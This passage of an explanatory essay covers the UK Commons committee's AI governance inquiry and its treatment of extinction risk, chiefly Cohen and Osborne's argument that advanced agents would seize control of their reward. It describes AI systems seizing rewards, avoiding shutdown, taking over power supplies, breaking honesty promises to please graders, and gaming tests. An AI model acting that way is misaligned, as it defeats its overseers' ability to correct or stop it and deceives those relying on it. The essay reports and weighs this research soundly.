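# The existential challenge in the House of Commons inquiry into the governance of AI

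## The committee, its inquiry and the Government's starting position

Between October 2022 and May 2024, a committee of the House of Commons, the elected chamber of the UK Parliament, examined how the country should govern artificial intelligence (AI). The committee, now called the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had to judge conflicting evidence on whether AI could cause human extinction, as part of its inquiry. It named twelve challenges for policymakers in an interim report in August 2023, the last of them "existential", and proposed a response to each in its final report in May 2024. A committee of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber, considered the same risk and came to different conclusions in February 2024.

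### How a select committee works

The Commons committee is a departmental select committee, which means that it examines the spending, administration and policy of one government department under Standing Order No. 152, one of the permanent rules of the House. The Hansard Society's *Select Committees* (2019) explains that most such committees have eleven members, shared among the parties roughly in proportion to their strength in the House, and that MPs of all parties elect the chair by secret ballot. Ministers, whips and other members of the Government cannot sit on them, so the members are backbenchers, although the Institute for Government's *Select committees* notes that many chairs are former ministers. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired this committee, had been Business Secretary.

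A committee chooses its own subjects. It publishes terms of reference, invites written evidence from anyone, and questions a smaller number of witnesses in public. The transcripts number the questions continuously from Q1, and each written submission to this inquiry has a number beginning with GAI. The committee then reports to the House with recommendations. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, the Government has undertaken to reply within two months "when possible". Replies often take longer, and the deadline is only a convention. In Hansard's *Point of Order*, the Chair of the House told an MP that the Chair had no power to make a department respond. Ministers do not have to accept any of a committee's recommendations.

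Since committees have to rely on persuasion, their chairs usually want every member behind a report, and the drafting process is designed to help achieve this. After the hearings, members discuss an outline of the argument and recommendations, and the Chair commissions a draft, which the committee's staff write using that discussion. According to UK Parliament's *Considering and amending reports*, a guide for MPs, members then suggest amendments and meet in private, where the Chair tries to settle differences informally. If that fails, or if someone wants a disagreement on the record, the Chair takes the committee through the text paragraph by paragraph and members vote on the points in dispute. The Chair votes only to break a tie, as UK Parliament's *Meeting procedures* notes. The committee publishes the votes in its formal minutes, alongside the report. A dissenting member can submit a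 complete alternative draft, but this is rare, and the great majority of reports go through without a vote.

Eight of the committee's eleven members met on 19 July 2023 to consider the interim report. Clark proposed the draft, the members agreed paragraphs 1 to 124 and the summary, and the minutes record no votes. Probably nobody present objected strongly enough to want the objection recorded. But the absence of votes is weak evidence that all eight held the same view of extinction risk, because any bargaining over the wording took place in private.

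### The inquiry

The inquiry opened on 20 October 2022, hours before Liz Truss resigned as Conservative leader, as the news site UKAuthority noted. The committee was then called the Science and Technology Committee. It became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023, after the Government created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Concerns about automated decisions, not extinction, prompted the inquiry. The launch announcement concentrated on biased algorithms and how people might challenge automated decisions. The inquiry's page, UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, listed bias, a lack of transparency and unexplained decisions as the committee's concerns. Clark spoke at the launch of machines "making more and more decisions that impact people's lives", in a statement quoted in City AM's *Government committee launches inquiry to regulate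 AI in the UK*. The deadline for written evidence was 25 November 2022, five days before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought large language models (AI systems trained on huge quantities of text) to a mass public.

In its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the committee gave the inquiry three questions:

- What effect does AI have on different areas of society and the economy?
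- Should the state regulate AI and its different uses, and if so how?
- What should Parliament make of the Government's own proposals for governing AI?

At that point the committee had six Conservative members, four Labour members and one from the Scottish National Party. By May 2024 one Conservative had replaced another, so the party balance was unchanged.

The committee received over 100 written submissions. On six days between 25 January and 24 May 2023, it heard 24 witnesses and asked them more than 500 questions. The witnesses included AI researchers and executives from Google, Microsoft and BT, but also a science teacher, the head of the actors' union Equity and the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence. Extinction was one of many subjects discussed. Three more hearings between October and December 2023, mostly with regulators, officials and the Secretary of State, brought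 the total to 33 witnesses, according to the committee's final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). Members also travelled to Boston, Washington and Brussels.

The committee finished its inquiry in a hurry after Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called a general election on 22 May 2024. Commons committees cease to exist when Parliament dissolves, and a draft report that members have not agreed by then cannot be published before the election. The committee's final report went to print on 23 May and appeared on 28 May, two days before the dissolution.

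### Three terms for the gravest dangers

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone on Earth would pose such a risk. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large-scale harm from which humanity could still recover, as it did from the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. This might happen if a system copied itself onto computers its operators could not reach.

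"Existential" and "catastrophic" describe how bad an outcome is, whereas loss of control is one way a bad outcome might come about. Either can occur without the other. A system that escaped its operators might do little damage before it failed, and a group with full control of its AI might use it to design a pathogen that killed millions. Someone who doubts that AI will ever escape human control therefore still has a reason to worry about catastrophe, and evidence about misuse does not settle whether loss of control is likely.

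### "High impact but low probability"

The Government had promised its proposals for 2022 but published them on 29 March 2023, the day of the committee's fourth hearing. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a White Paper (a formal statement of intended policy) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out five principles on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Existing regulators would apply these in their own fields, at first without any new legal duty to do so, and there would be no new AI regulator. A small set of central functions inside government would monitor the arrangement, and one of these would assess risks that fell between the regulators.

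The Government's description of extinction risk is part of this last proposal, in a box in section 3.3.1 headed "Supporting coherence in risk assessment". Ministers wrote that the central risk function would monitor future risks, including "high impact but low probability" ones, and gave two examples: existential risks from artificial general intelligence, and AI biosecurity risks. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and the biosecurity example presumably refers to AI that helps someone make or release a dangerous organism. The phrase therefore covers more than extinction, and it describes what a monitoring team should watch for. Ministers began the next paragraph by remarking that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk".

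Ministers gave no figure or range for the probability they described as low, and did not say what period it covered. None of the White Paper's 179 footnotes supports the claim.

The wording was already familiar in Whitehall. In 2012 the Government Office for Science published the *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks*, which the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence had commissioned to improve how departments identify and manage such risks. *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter for the Government chief scientific adviser's annual report, urged policymakers to take account of "low-probability, high-impact risks" that could end in human extinction. The Government's 2021 review of security and foreign policy referred to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats", a line that the Oxford working paper *'Three lines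 of defence' in UK risk management* (2021) quoted with approval. The White Paper put its own phrase in quotation marks without citing a source. The Government was most likely borrowing a standard planning category and had made no fresh assessment of AI.

The phrase is useful for planning because it stops officials from dismissing a danger merely for being unlikely. When it is applied to AI, however, it needs a number, or at least an argument, because "low" can cover an enormous range. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives, while a one-in-a-thousand chance means eight million. Many people would call both probabilities low, yet the two would justify very different amounts of public money and regulation.

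Some specialists would not have accepted the word. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had told an earlier Lords inquiry into risk planning, in *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, that the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years was "very roughly" one in six. This figure is a personal judgement, and it combines AI with pandemics, nuclear conflict and extreme climate change, so it cannot be compared directly with the White Paper's position on AI alone. Still, a well-known researcher had given Parliament a figure that was far from negligible, and the White Paper contains no answer to it.

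Even so, people who worked on extinction risk had some cause to be pleased. A researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) called it encouraging that the new function would cover existential risks, and offered to advise on how to set it up. The subject was now on an official list of things to monitor, though with the label "low probability".

### The statement of May 2023

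On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement for scientists and public figures to sign. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work behind modern neural networks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems, also signed.

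The third winner of that award, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not sign. He thought the fear far-fetched, arguing that the systems then in use were a long way from human intelligence and that engineers would design later ones to be safe. In June he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated the question against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark at a public event in Toronto. Other critics, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, held that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing, for instance through discriminatory decisions, and that it suited the companies responsible.

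LeCun disputed how likely the danger was, while Gebru and Bender also disputed what deserved attention first. The statement contained no probability or account of how extinction would happen, so a person could sign it and still reasonably agree with the Government that the probability was low. The Washington think tank CSIS, for example, argues in *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* that even a small existential risk deserves attention, and notes that NASA has been spending $150 million a year to find and track large asteroids.

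For the committee, the signatures were evidence that the concern had serious scientific support, while the public quarrel was evidence that scientists disagreed. It could not ask the 24 witnesses it had called so far about either, because the last of them had given evidence on 24 May, six days before the statement came out.

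## The argument for extinction risk put to the committee in January 2023

The committee heard the case for extinction risk on the first morning of its public hearings, 25 January 2023, from two researchers at the University of Oxford. Professor Maike Osborne, whom the parliamentary record names as Michael Osborne, was a professor of machine learning and had co-founded an AI company, Mind Foundry. Michael Cohen was her doctoral student. Both had submitted written evidence (GAI0046 and GAI0116), and the Conservative MP Aaron Bell remarked on its use of the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk". Osborne and Cohen had published the argument together the year before, so their testimonies were not independent of each other.

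Most of the 54 questions were about topics other than extinction, such as how to define AI, biased data, parole decisions and jobs. Extinction came up at Q28, when Tracey Crouch asked what risks AI posed to its users and to people who encountered it in everyday life. Cohen replied that superhuman AI, meaning AI that did almost any task better than people, carried a different class of risk: "it could kill everyone" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

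Bell later asked Osborne how realistic this bleak scenario was. Osborne called it realistic because AI was an attempt to capture whatever had allowed humans to change the face of the Earth. If the attempt succeeded, Osborne said, the technology would be as dangerous to people as people had been to the dodo and other species. This argument is broader than Cohen's because it does not depend on how developers train AI, but it is less specific about what would go wrong.

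Osborne had told the same hearing that AI was "very far from human-level intelligence". ChatGPT at the time could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with a pair of scissors and a sticking plaster. This assessment was consistent with Osborne's other answer, which concerned a possible later technology rather than the systems of the day. Osborne thought AI at least as capable as people might arrive this century, but did not think it was imminent.

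Two early accounts of the hearing left out extinction. Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom* led with competition between technology companies. Mumby's (2023) article for Osborne's college, *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI*, concentrated on bias, jobs and regulation. The committee, however, quoted the evidence on extinction in its interim report that August.

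### From training by reward to seizing the reward

Cohen's argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, takes actions and receives a numerical signal, called the reward. The agent learns how its actions affect the reward and picks the actions it predicts will produce the most reward.

He compared this with training a dog. The dog does what its owner likes because that is how it gets treats, but if it finds the treat cupboard it can help itself. If someone tried to train a bear in the woods the same way, it would probably take the whole bag of treats by force. The training method is the same, but the bear has more power to get at the treats. If AI is similar, people can infer little from a weak system's good behaviour about what it would do once it was strong.

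Osborne had already told the MPs about another dog, which people in Paris in 1908 rewarded with steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. In that story, people had rewarded the wrong thing and could have avoided the mistake with more thought. But Cohen's problem would remain even if people knew exactly what they wanted and could measure it perfectly.

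The evidence drew on *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), in which Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that an agent which learns its goal from observations "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The message is the reward, and the referent is whatever the agent is supposed to learn about the world from the reward.

Cohen's own illustration is a magic box that displays a number between zero and one that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from what it has observed so far whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. A capable agent could find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, because the reward reaches the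 agent through the camera. From then on, the plan with the highest expected reward would be to control what the camera sees, whatever happens to the world.

The argument needs a further step to reach human extinction. People would object to an agent that had seized its reward, and would try to remove the paper or switch the agent off, so a plan for keeping the reward has to deal with people and then with rarer threats. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen said that an agent could always use more energy to make its sensors more secure, and always would, even to guard against a comet. Cutting the risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million is still an improvement, and the agent's calculation doesn't count the energy used as a loss. The agent could cause extinction without being hostile, because people need energy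 to grow food. Cohen told the committee that the agent's efforts "would leave us without any energy for ourselves".

### The assumptions behind the conclusion

All of this is conditional. Cohen explained the paper's six assumptions one at a time in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
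2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it runs a test whenever the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It does not begin by treating "reward is what the camera sees" as far less likely than "reward is what the box shows".
4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward, which in practice means power over anyone who might interfere.
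6. An agent far more capable than its opponents will probably beat them in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen acknowledged that several of the argument's assumptions can fail. For a program that only plays chess, "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and a person watching the board, so the program would never test the second. He had designed an agent that did not plan in the way the argument requires. He had also proposed sealing an agent in a room with the person who rewards it and having it count only the reward it received before that person left, so that none of its actions would give it power outside the room.

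The argument depends most on the assumption about lasting control, which also has the least evidence. One of the podcast's hosts pointed out that large groups of people had tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it was hard, but his argument assumes an agent much more capable than any of those groups. He accepted that such an agent might be 80 years away, though he thought it unlikely to take that long.

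### Why the planning horizon matters

The argument also depends on the agent looking far enough ahead. Suppose that an agent earns 0.9 a step by doing its task. Seizing the reward takes five steps, during which it earns nothing, and then it earns 1 a step. Over *T* steps, the task earns 0.9*T* and seizing the reward earns *T* − 5, which is more only if *T* is greater than 50.

| Steps the agent plans for | Doing the task | Seizing the reward |
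|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 15 |
| 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 90 | 95 |

An agent does better by working if it plans fewer than 50 steps ahead, and by seizing the reward if it plans further. Raising the reward for work to 0.99 a step moves the break-even point to 500 steps, but an agent that plans further ahead than that still does better by seizing the reward.

These sums are based on a seizure that is certain to succeed. If people would instead switch the agent off after a failed attempt, leaving it with nothing, then over 100 steps the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above about 95% (90 divided by 95). The chance has to be above 90% however long the horizon. A weaker agent would earn more by carrying on with its task. Cohen said much the same in the interview. He said that an agent that could not take control would be shut down as soon as it did anything that looked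 bad, so trying would be a poor choice. An awkward consequence is that we should expect weak systems to behave well whether he is right or wrong.

The calculation explains why the witnesses did not want restrictions on AI in general. A program that only makes predictions has no future reward to protect, and an agent concerned only with the next hour has little time to gain anything by seizing control. On this account, the danger comes from long-term planning agents, which use a learned model of the world to choose actions for their distant results. It is harder to say where "long-term" begins, because the break-even point for a real system would depend on how quickly it could take control, which nobody knows. Cohen said that extending the planning horizon made him nervous.

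### Would the agent pursue reward at all?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed an earlier step. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations came just before it, rather than giving an agent a goal. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the computations that get stronger are about spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but it would have little reason to press it. Doing so would train it to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor, a bad result by the standards it has already acquired. Turner added that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their aim in life.

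In the podcast interview, Cohen replied that an agent placed in one unfamiliar video game after another has to watch something, such as the score, to find out what it is supposed to achieve, and that it can interfere with whatever it watches. He also doubted that a system could, "without trying", earn far more reward than any person could. He thought evolution was slow and could respond only to what had really happened, whereas a training algorithm can test an agent's behaviour in imagined situations and correct it.

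Turner and Cohen were partly discussing different kinds of machine. Turner's essay addresses methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a learned model of the world for it to plan with. He did not rule out that some agents would come to value reward. Cohen's argument is strongest for an agent that plans and must work out new goals as it goes along, while Turner's account seems more plausible for a system that does one fixed job. How far Cohen's argument applies therefore depends largely on which kind of system companies build.

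Another response accepts that agents may pursue reward and tries to remove the incentive to tamper with it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) used diagrams of cause and effect to work out when an agent has this incentive, and described changes to the agent's objective that would remove it. Hutter then co-wrote the 2022 paper with Cohen and Osborne, in which they discussed several safer designs and their concerns about each. They were describing what to expect if developers made ordinary methods much more powerful and took no special precautions, and did not think the outcome inevitable.

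### What trained models have shown since

In January 2023 this dispute was mostly theoretical. Since then researchers have tested part of it on large language models. Testing is hard because a model that does what its developers want usually behaves identically to one that does what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who valued honesty. For the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders valued finishing the task at all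 costs. If the copies then behaved differently, the likely cause was what they had learned about the grader and the leaders.

The team applied this to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A version from late in the run broke it 87% and 9% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

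The 87% does not mean that the documents taught the late version to cheat, because it broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of them. Learning that the grader would reward honesty did change its behaviour. This is still worrying, because it suggests that the model's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

The same pattern appeared in 14 sets of coding tasks, where the preferences were about harmless style choices such as which quotation marks to use. The tendency to side with the grader generally rose during training. It was much stronger in a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in that version, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

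Højmark and colleagues also collected evidence from other developers' models. Anthropic found internal signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. Højmark's team also cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that training a model to cheat for reward made it more likely to misbehave in situations unlike those it had trained on.

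These results support Cohen on one important point, that training by reward can produce systems that keep track of what earns reward and act on it against their developers' wishes. Turner had noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed language models, which learn from text before any training by reward begins. That text includes discussion of rewards and graders, which may make it easier for training to strengthen reasoning about them.

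But Turner had set a stricter test, under which an agent was a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose reward over finishing the task when it could not have both. In the promise experiment, the grader rewarded finishing the task, so a model that sided with the grader was also doing the task. Models have rarely tampered directly with their reward in experiments. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the chance to rewrite its own reward function, and it did so in well under 1% of some 33,000 trials.

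It remains unproved that such behaviour could lead to extinction. None of these experiments tested whether an AI system could gain lasting control of its reward, or whether people could stop it. A model that breaks a promise to finish a piece of code shows, at least in a narrow setting, a motive that Cohen's argument depends on, but not the power to act on it at everyone else's expense.

### Remedies and timelines

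Crouch said Cohen had implied that nothing could mitigate the danger he described. "No, it can," Cohen answered. He thought rules should cover only "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world" rather than AI in general, partly because nobody could agree on a definition of AI. A system that imitated people, he said, would be no more likely to take over the world than the people it imitated, and could still be worth a great deal of money. Regulators would examine the design of the training algorithm, because the models it produced might be too complicated to inspect.

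Cohen's rule against a class of algorithm fitted awkwardly with Osborne's earlier advice, which the chair, Greg Clark, had summed up as governance by application. The rule would apply equally in a hospital, a bank or a laboratory. Osborne nevertheless endorsed everything Cohen had said, and made room for both approaches by distinguishing questions about which uses of AI to allow from questions about how to build it. The Government's White Paper, published two months later, relied on separate regulators for separate fields, so it is hard to see which regulator would have enforced Cohen's rule.

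Predictive systems have also become harder to distinguish from planning systems. Cohen observed in the podcast interview that ChatGPT, unlike the first three GPT models, had learned partly by maximising a reward, and developers have since greatly expanded this kind of training. A rule that exempted predictive models in 2023 would now have to account for many commercial systems that both predict and plan.

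Bell asked whether regulation was realistic, since it would need to be global and no country would be obliged to obey it. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would in fact kill everyone. If everybody understood what it did, "there is no space race for it". That is correct, but the example assumes agreement about the danger, which would be difficult to reach. A government that put the chance of disaster at 1%, and the chance of dominance at 99%, might well join the race. Cohen did make shared understanding his condition, but the public quarrel over the extinction statement four months later showed how far even the leading scientists were from it.

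Osborne found some hope in the control of nuclear weapons, whose use countries had been "pretty good at regulating" for several decades despite the strategic advantage they offered. If governments came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous, they might make similar arrangements. The comparison is weak because governments would have to act before AI had demonstrated its danger, whereas everyone had seen what a nuclear weapon could do by August 1945.

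She was more worried about where AI development was heading. She said the United States and China were in an AI arms race, and so were the technology companies. Google had said publicly that it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted when releasing AI tools, because of competition from OpenAI. She wanted governments to stop these races, adopt the precautionary principle and "play for as much time as we can".

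Cohen was confident that nothing he had described would happen within weeks, and thought there were "several years at least" before it did. He saw a small chance of it happening within five years, and a chance that it would not happen for another 60. He recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, and warned that AI might look much the same as usual only months before the danger arrived. Osborne expected people to keep their advantage in work such as leadership and negotiation for at least five years, and said predictions became "much murkier" after that.

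The committee could not work out when to act from forecasts that ranged so widely. Cohen argued for acting early by comparing the consequences of being wrong. If superhuman AI came late, preparations would have been premature, but if it came soon and nobody had prepared, "we are out of luck".

### The MPs' objections

Bell thought the fear resembled an earlier one, that the particle accelerator at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, might accidentally end the universe. Cohen accepted that the two looked alike at first, but said academics had stopped worrying about CERN after looking more closely and were still concerned about AI after doing the same.

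This was a fair reply to the suggestion that all such fears are silly, though it made academic opinion sound more united than it was. The comparison also works against Cohen in one respect. Physicists could reassure the public about CERN by pointing out that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions in the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years. No such record exists for superhuman AI, so the danger is harder both to dismiss and to establish.

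Stephen Metcalfe, who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI, asked, "Surely we can just pull the plug?" Cohen agreed that people could do so with the systems of the day, but said that a system much more capable than people in every field would presumably avoid alarming anyone while they could still switch it off, and might make itself harder to switch off before they noticed. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and then asked whether developers could at least check that a system behaved consistently.

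Metcalfe did not say which part he found unrealistic, so the Science and Technology Committee never heard the two sides argue the point. Whether people could switch off such a capable system hardly matters if he meant that it would never exist, but if he accepted that it might, Cohen's answer is serious, because an off switch helps only if someone sees a reason to use it.

Cohen was similarly doubtful about consistency checks. He said repeated tests might be useful in some settings but would "not help much" in finding out whether a system would do something catastrophic. Højmark and colleagues later gave this some support by publishing examples of models that identified an experiment as a test and gave the answer the testers appeared to want. The team selected these examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

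Katherine Fletcher, a biologist by training, asked whether regulators could keep AI in check by making it depend on resources that people controlled, such as electricity and maintenance, since competition for resources restrains people. Cohen answered that a sufficiently advanced system would come to treat an electrical failure as a threat to its goals. He saw this as part of the problem, because the system would then have a reason to take control of its power supply. When Fletcher suggested a rule that the AI was "beholden to a higher master", he said he was less confident that anyone could write one.

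After Clark ended the session, Fletcher apologised to the next panel for getting over-excited. She said there were "apocalyptic things" to regulate properly, but the UK also had to embrace the opportunity. She then asked the panel what excited them about AI in the British economy.

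## Witnesses who doubted the danger or stressed other risks, February to May 2023

On the morning of 22 February 2023, four weeks after hearing from the Oxford researchers, the committee put their warning to witnesses from three companies that were developing or using AI. Aaron Bell took the chair because Greg Clark was busy with a bill of his own. The witnesses were Hugh Milward, who ran corporate, external and legal affairs at Microsoft UK; Jen Gennai, who had founded the Google team that checks the company's products against its ethical principles; and Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer at BT and a member of the AI Council, which advised the Government. All three knew how their companies managed AI, but none appeared as a research scientist.

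Stephen Metcalfe raised the subject first. In January he had said that Cohen's account of a system that avoids being switched off was unrealistic. Now he told the companies that an AI might decide "we are the problem and that it should remove us from that loop", because people were getting in the way of its task, and he asked whether anyone was working to prevent this. Milward recommended the example of Mary Warnock, the philosopher whose 1980s inquiry into human embryology produced principles that outlasted the science of the day. Gennai said Google consulted futurists and tested its plans against imagined scenarios. Joseph praised the Government's plan to rely on separate regulators and wanted more international cooperation. These were sensible ways to prepare for surprises in general, but nobody said whether an AI could do what Metcalfe had described.

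### Fletcher's question to the companies

Katherine Fletcher compared AI systems to cars, from the Model T Ford to the Bugatti Veyron, and asked whether the same regulation would suit them all. Milward thought it would, because the law should regulate what people used AI for, not the technology. Fletcher replied that long-term planning algorithms did not fit the comparison. She said an algorithm cleverer than people might decide that the best way to complete its mission was to remove all the cows from the planet, or all the humans. Anyone could turn off a Bugatti, she said, but she asked whether they could stop such an algorithm without unplugging every server in the world.

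Milward answered, "I do not know what a long-term planning algorithm is," according to the transcript of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. He added that Microsoft was certainly not developing one. The phrase was Cohen's and is not a standard term, so an executive could know something about the technology without recognising it. But such systems existed in a limited form. In 2019 DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had described MuZero, a program that learned its own model of games such as chess and Go and used it to plan its moves. Milward's answer shows that Microsoft had not prepared him for the question, but it is very weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

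Milward had said several times that regulation should deal with uses, but he conceded that principles should also cover how an algorithm operated, and that Parliament should keep an eye on extreme cases. Fletcher suggested the description "low likelihood but high risk", and Milward agreed. The White Paper used almost the same description five weeks later. Neither Fletcher nor Milward gave a reason for thinking the likelihood low.

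Gennai responded to the argument directly. She said that people set an AI system's objective, choose its data, test it and monitor it, so she would "maybe not share the same concern" that it could get out of control.

Cohen accepts that people set the objective, as his example of the magic box showed. Suppose a company tells a capable agent to maximise its customers' satisfaction scores. The agent could serve the customers better, or it could alter the database that holds the scores. Either would raise the scores, although nobody at the company wanted the database altered. Choosing the objective does not determine which the agent will do, so Gennai's reply does not refute Cohen's main claim. The o3 experiments also count against the reply, because people had set every part of that model's training and it still tended to side with the grader.

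Gennai herself had given the committee an everyday example of the gap. When Dawn Butler asked about misinformation, Gennai acknowledged that language models made things up in reply to harmless questions, which Google had presumably not intended, and said the company had hundreds of researchers working on the problem.

Her reply is more persuasive as a point about choice. "A human has decided to design an AI to do that," she said, and it is true that nobody has to build a long-term planning agent. Cohen relied on the same fact when he proposed rules against building them. But the fact supports his case for regulation, because without rules, safety would depend on every capable developer choosing not to build one. Joseph had told the committee that morning that technology companies had been in "very much an arms race" for ten or twenty years.

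Joseph said he was not aware of BT working on such models either. He thought Fletcher's example might belong in a category of unacceptable risk, and that regulators would need people with the skills to deal with it. When she asked how anyone could supervise a system whose reasoning was hidden, he suggested keeping a person involved, checking continually, and using other AI models to test whether the results were right. He agreed that a person could monitor a system's actions without understanding its reasoning.

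That seems reasonable for the systems Joseph had described to the MPs, which planned engineers' journeys and detected nuisance calls. If an engineer's route is bad, somebody notices and corrects it. Cohen was worried about a system capable enough to behave well until nobody could correct it, so checking its actions before then would reveal nothing. Joseph also said that a person working with an algorithm always did better than either alone. If so, companies have a commercial reason to keep people involved, but they would lose that reason once people stopped improving the results.

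Microsoft and Google both learned about faults partly by releasing products. Milward called a journalist's recent long conversation with Microsoft's new search chatbot "concerning", but said the company could fix such problems very quickly and would not have learned about this one without letting people use the system. Gennai likewise said that some harms became visible only in the real world. Learning from faults after release is a good way to improve a chatbot, but it would not work for a fault that caused extinction, because nobody would be left to fix it.

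The three companies never had to answer the strongest form of Cohen's argument, because nobody told the panel that he expected trouble even from a perfectly specified goal. Fletcher's main example was an algorithm that cured climate change by getting rid of cows. In that example, as in Osborne's story of the Paris dog, people give a machine the wrong goal. A natural response is to specify the goal more carefully, and Gennai and Joseph answered along those lines. None of the witnesses said how likely the scenario was in our lifetimes, although Fletcher finished by thanking them for their perspective on that question.

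### Hall and Shadbolt

The second panel that morning had more technical authority. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, had co-written the Government's 2017 review of the AI industry. Sir Nigel Shadbolt of the University of Oxford had worked on AI since the late 1970s. Bell asked them whether the big technology companies were taking the risks seriously enough.

Hall used most of her answer to argue that the UK needed large language models of its own. She thought a model trained on reliable NHS records could be extremely powerful, and did not want the UK to depend on foreign technology for it. China already had several models. She said "now is not the time to stop" and that the UK had to keep its "foot on the accelerator".

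Osborne had looked at the same competition in January and concluded that governments should stop the race, whereas Hall and Joseph thought the UK should speed up. The positions reflect different fears. If the main danger is dependence on American or Chinese companies, a British model reduces it, but if the main danger is that competition makes everyone careless, another competitor could increase it. The committee did not ask Hall or Joseph about that trade-off.

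Shadbolt was encouraged that the companies were well informed and alert to the issues. He too wanted British capability, but partly for safety, because university researchers needed enough computing power to test commercial systems as hard as the companies did. He called the idea that people must accept systems they could not explain "a counsel of despair". Researchers were already working on ways to make AI explainable, and he thought society should demand it. Hall pointed out that people cannot always explain their own decisions. She did not want regulation to wait for the research, and proposed auditing unexplained systems by testing them in simulations.

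Shadbolt's model for safety-critical uses of AI was aviation software, which manufacturers test exhaustively to make sure it performs as expected. He did not think every AI system needed that treatment. The comparison sets a high standard but fits Cohen's problem imperfectly, because Cohen's agent might recognise a test and change its behaviour to pass, which flight software does not do. Explanations might help more, if accurate, because they could reveal what a system was trying to do before it did it.

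Fletcher then asked whether regulators could give an AI rules to follow from the start, including an understanding that it depended on electricity. She called them "the AI ten commandments", beginning with a ban on killing. Hall thought the idea was great, and Shadbolt compared it to the way medical ethics had developed concepts such as informed consent. Fletcher did not mention Cohen's doubt that anyone could write such a rule, so the committee missed a chance to find out whether Hall and Shadbolt, both senior computer scientists, shared it.

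No MP asked Hall or Shadbolt whether AI could cause extinction, and neither of them raised the possibility or denied it. Shadbolt did return to Fletcher's questions about what he called "self-serving systems", which he found very interesting, and noted that some modern malware already used machine learning as it copied itself between computers. In closing, he favoured the British legal habit of responding to harms over trying to anticipate everything in one sweeping law. This advice is harder to reconcile with Cohen's, because that habit has worked well for dangers that start small, while Cohen described a danger that might give no useful warning.

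Shadbolt's main recommendation was to improve people's understanding of data. The Open Data Institute, which he chairs, made a similar point. A witness at the inquiry's first hearing had remarked that people used to call AI "maths", and the institute responded that it would replace that word with "data".

### Medicine, schools and the creative industries

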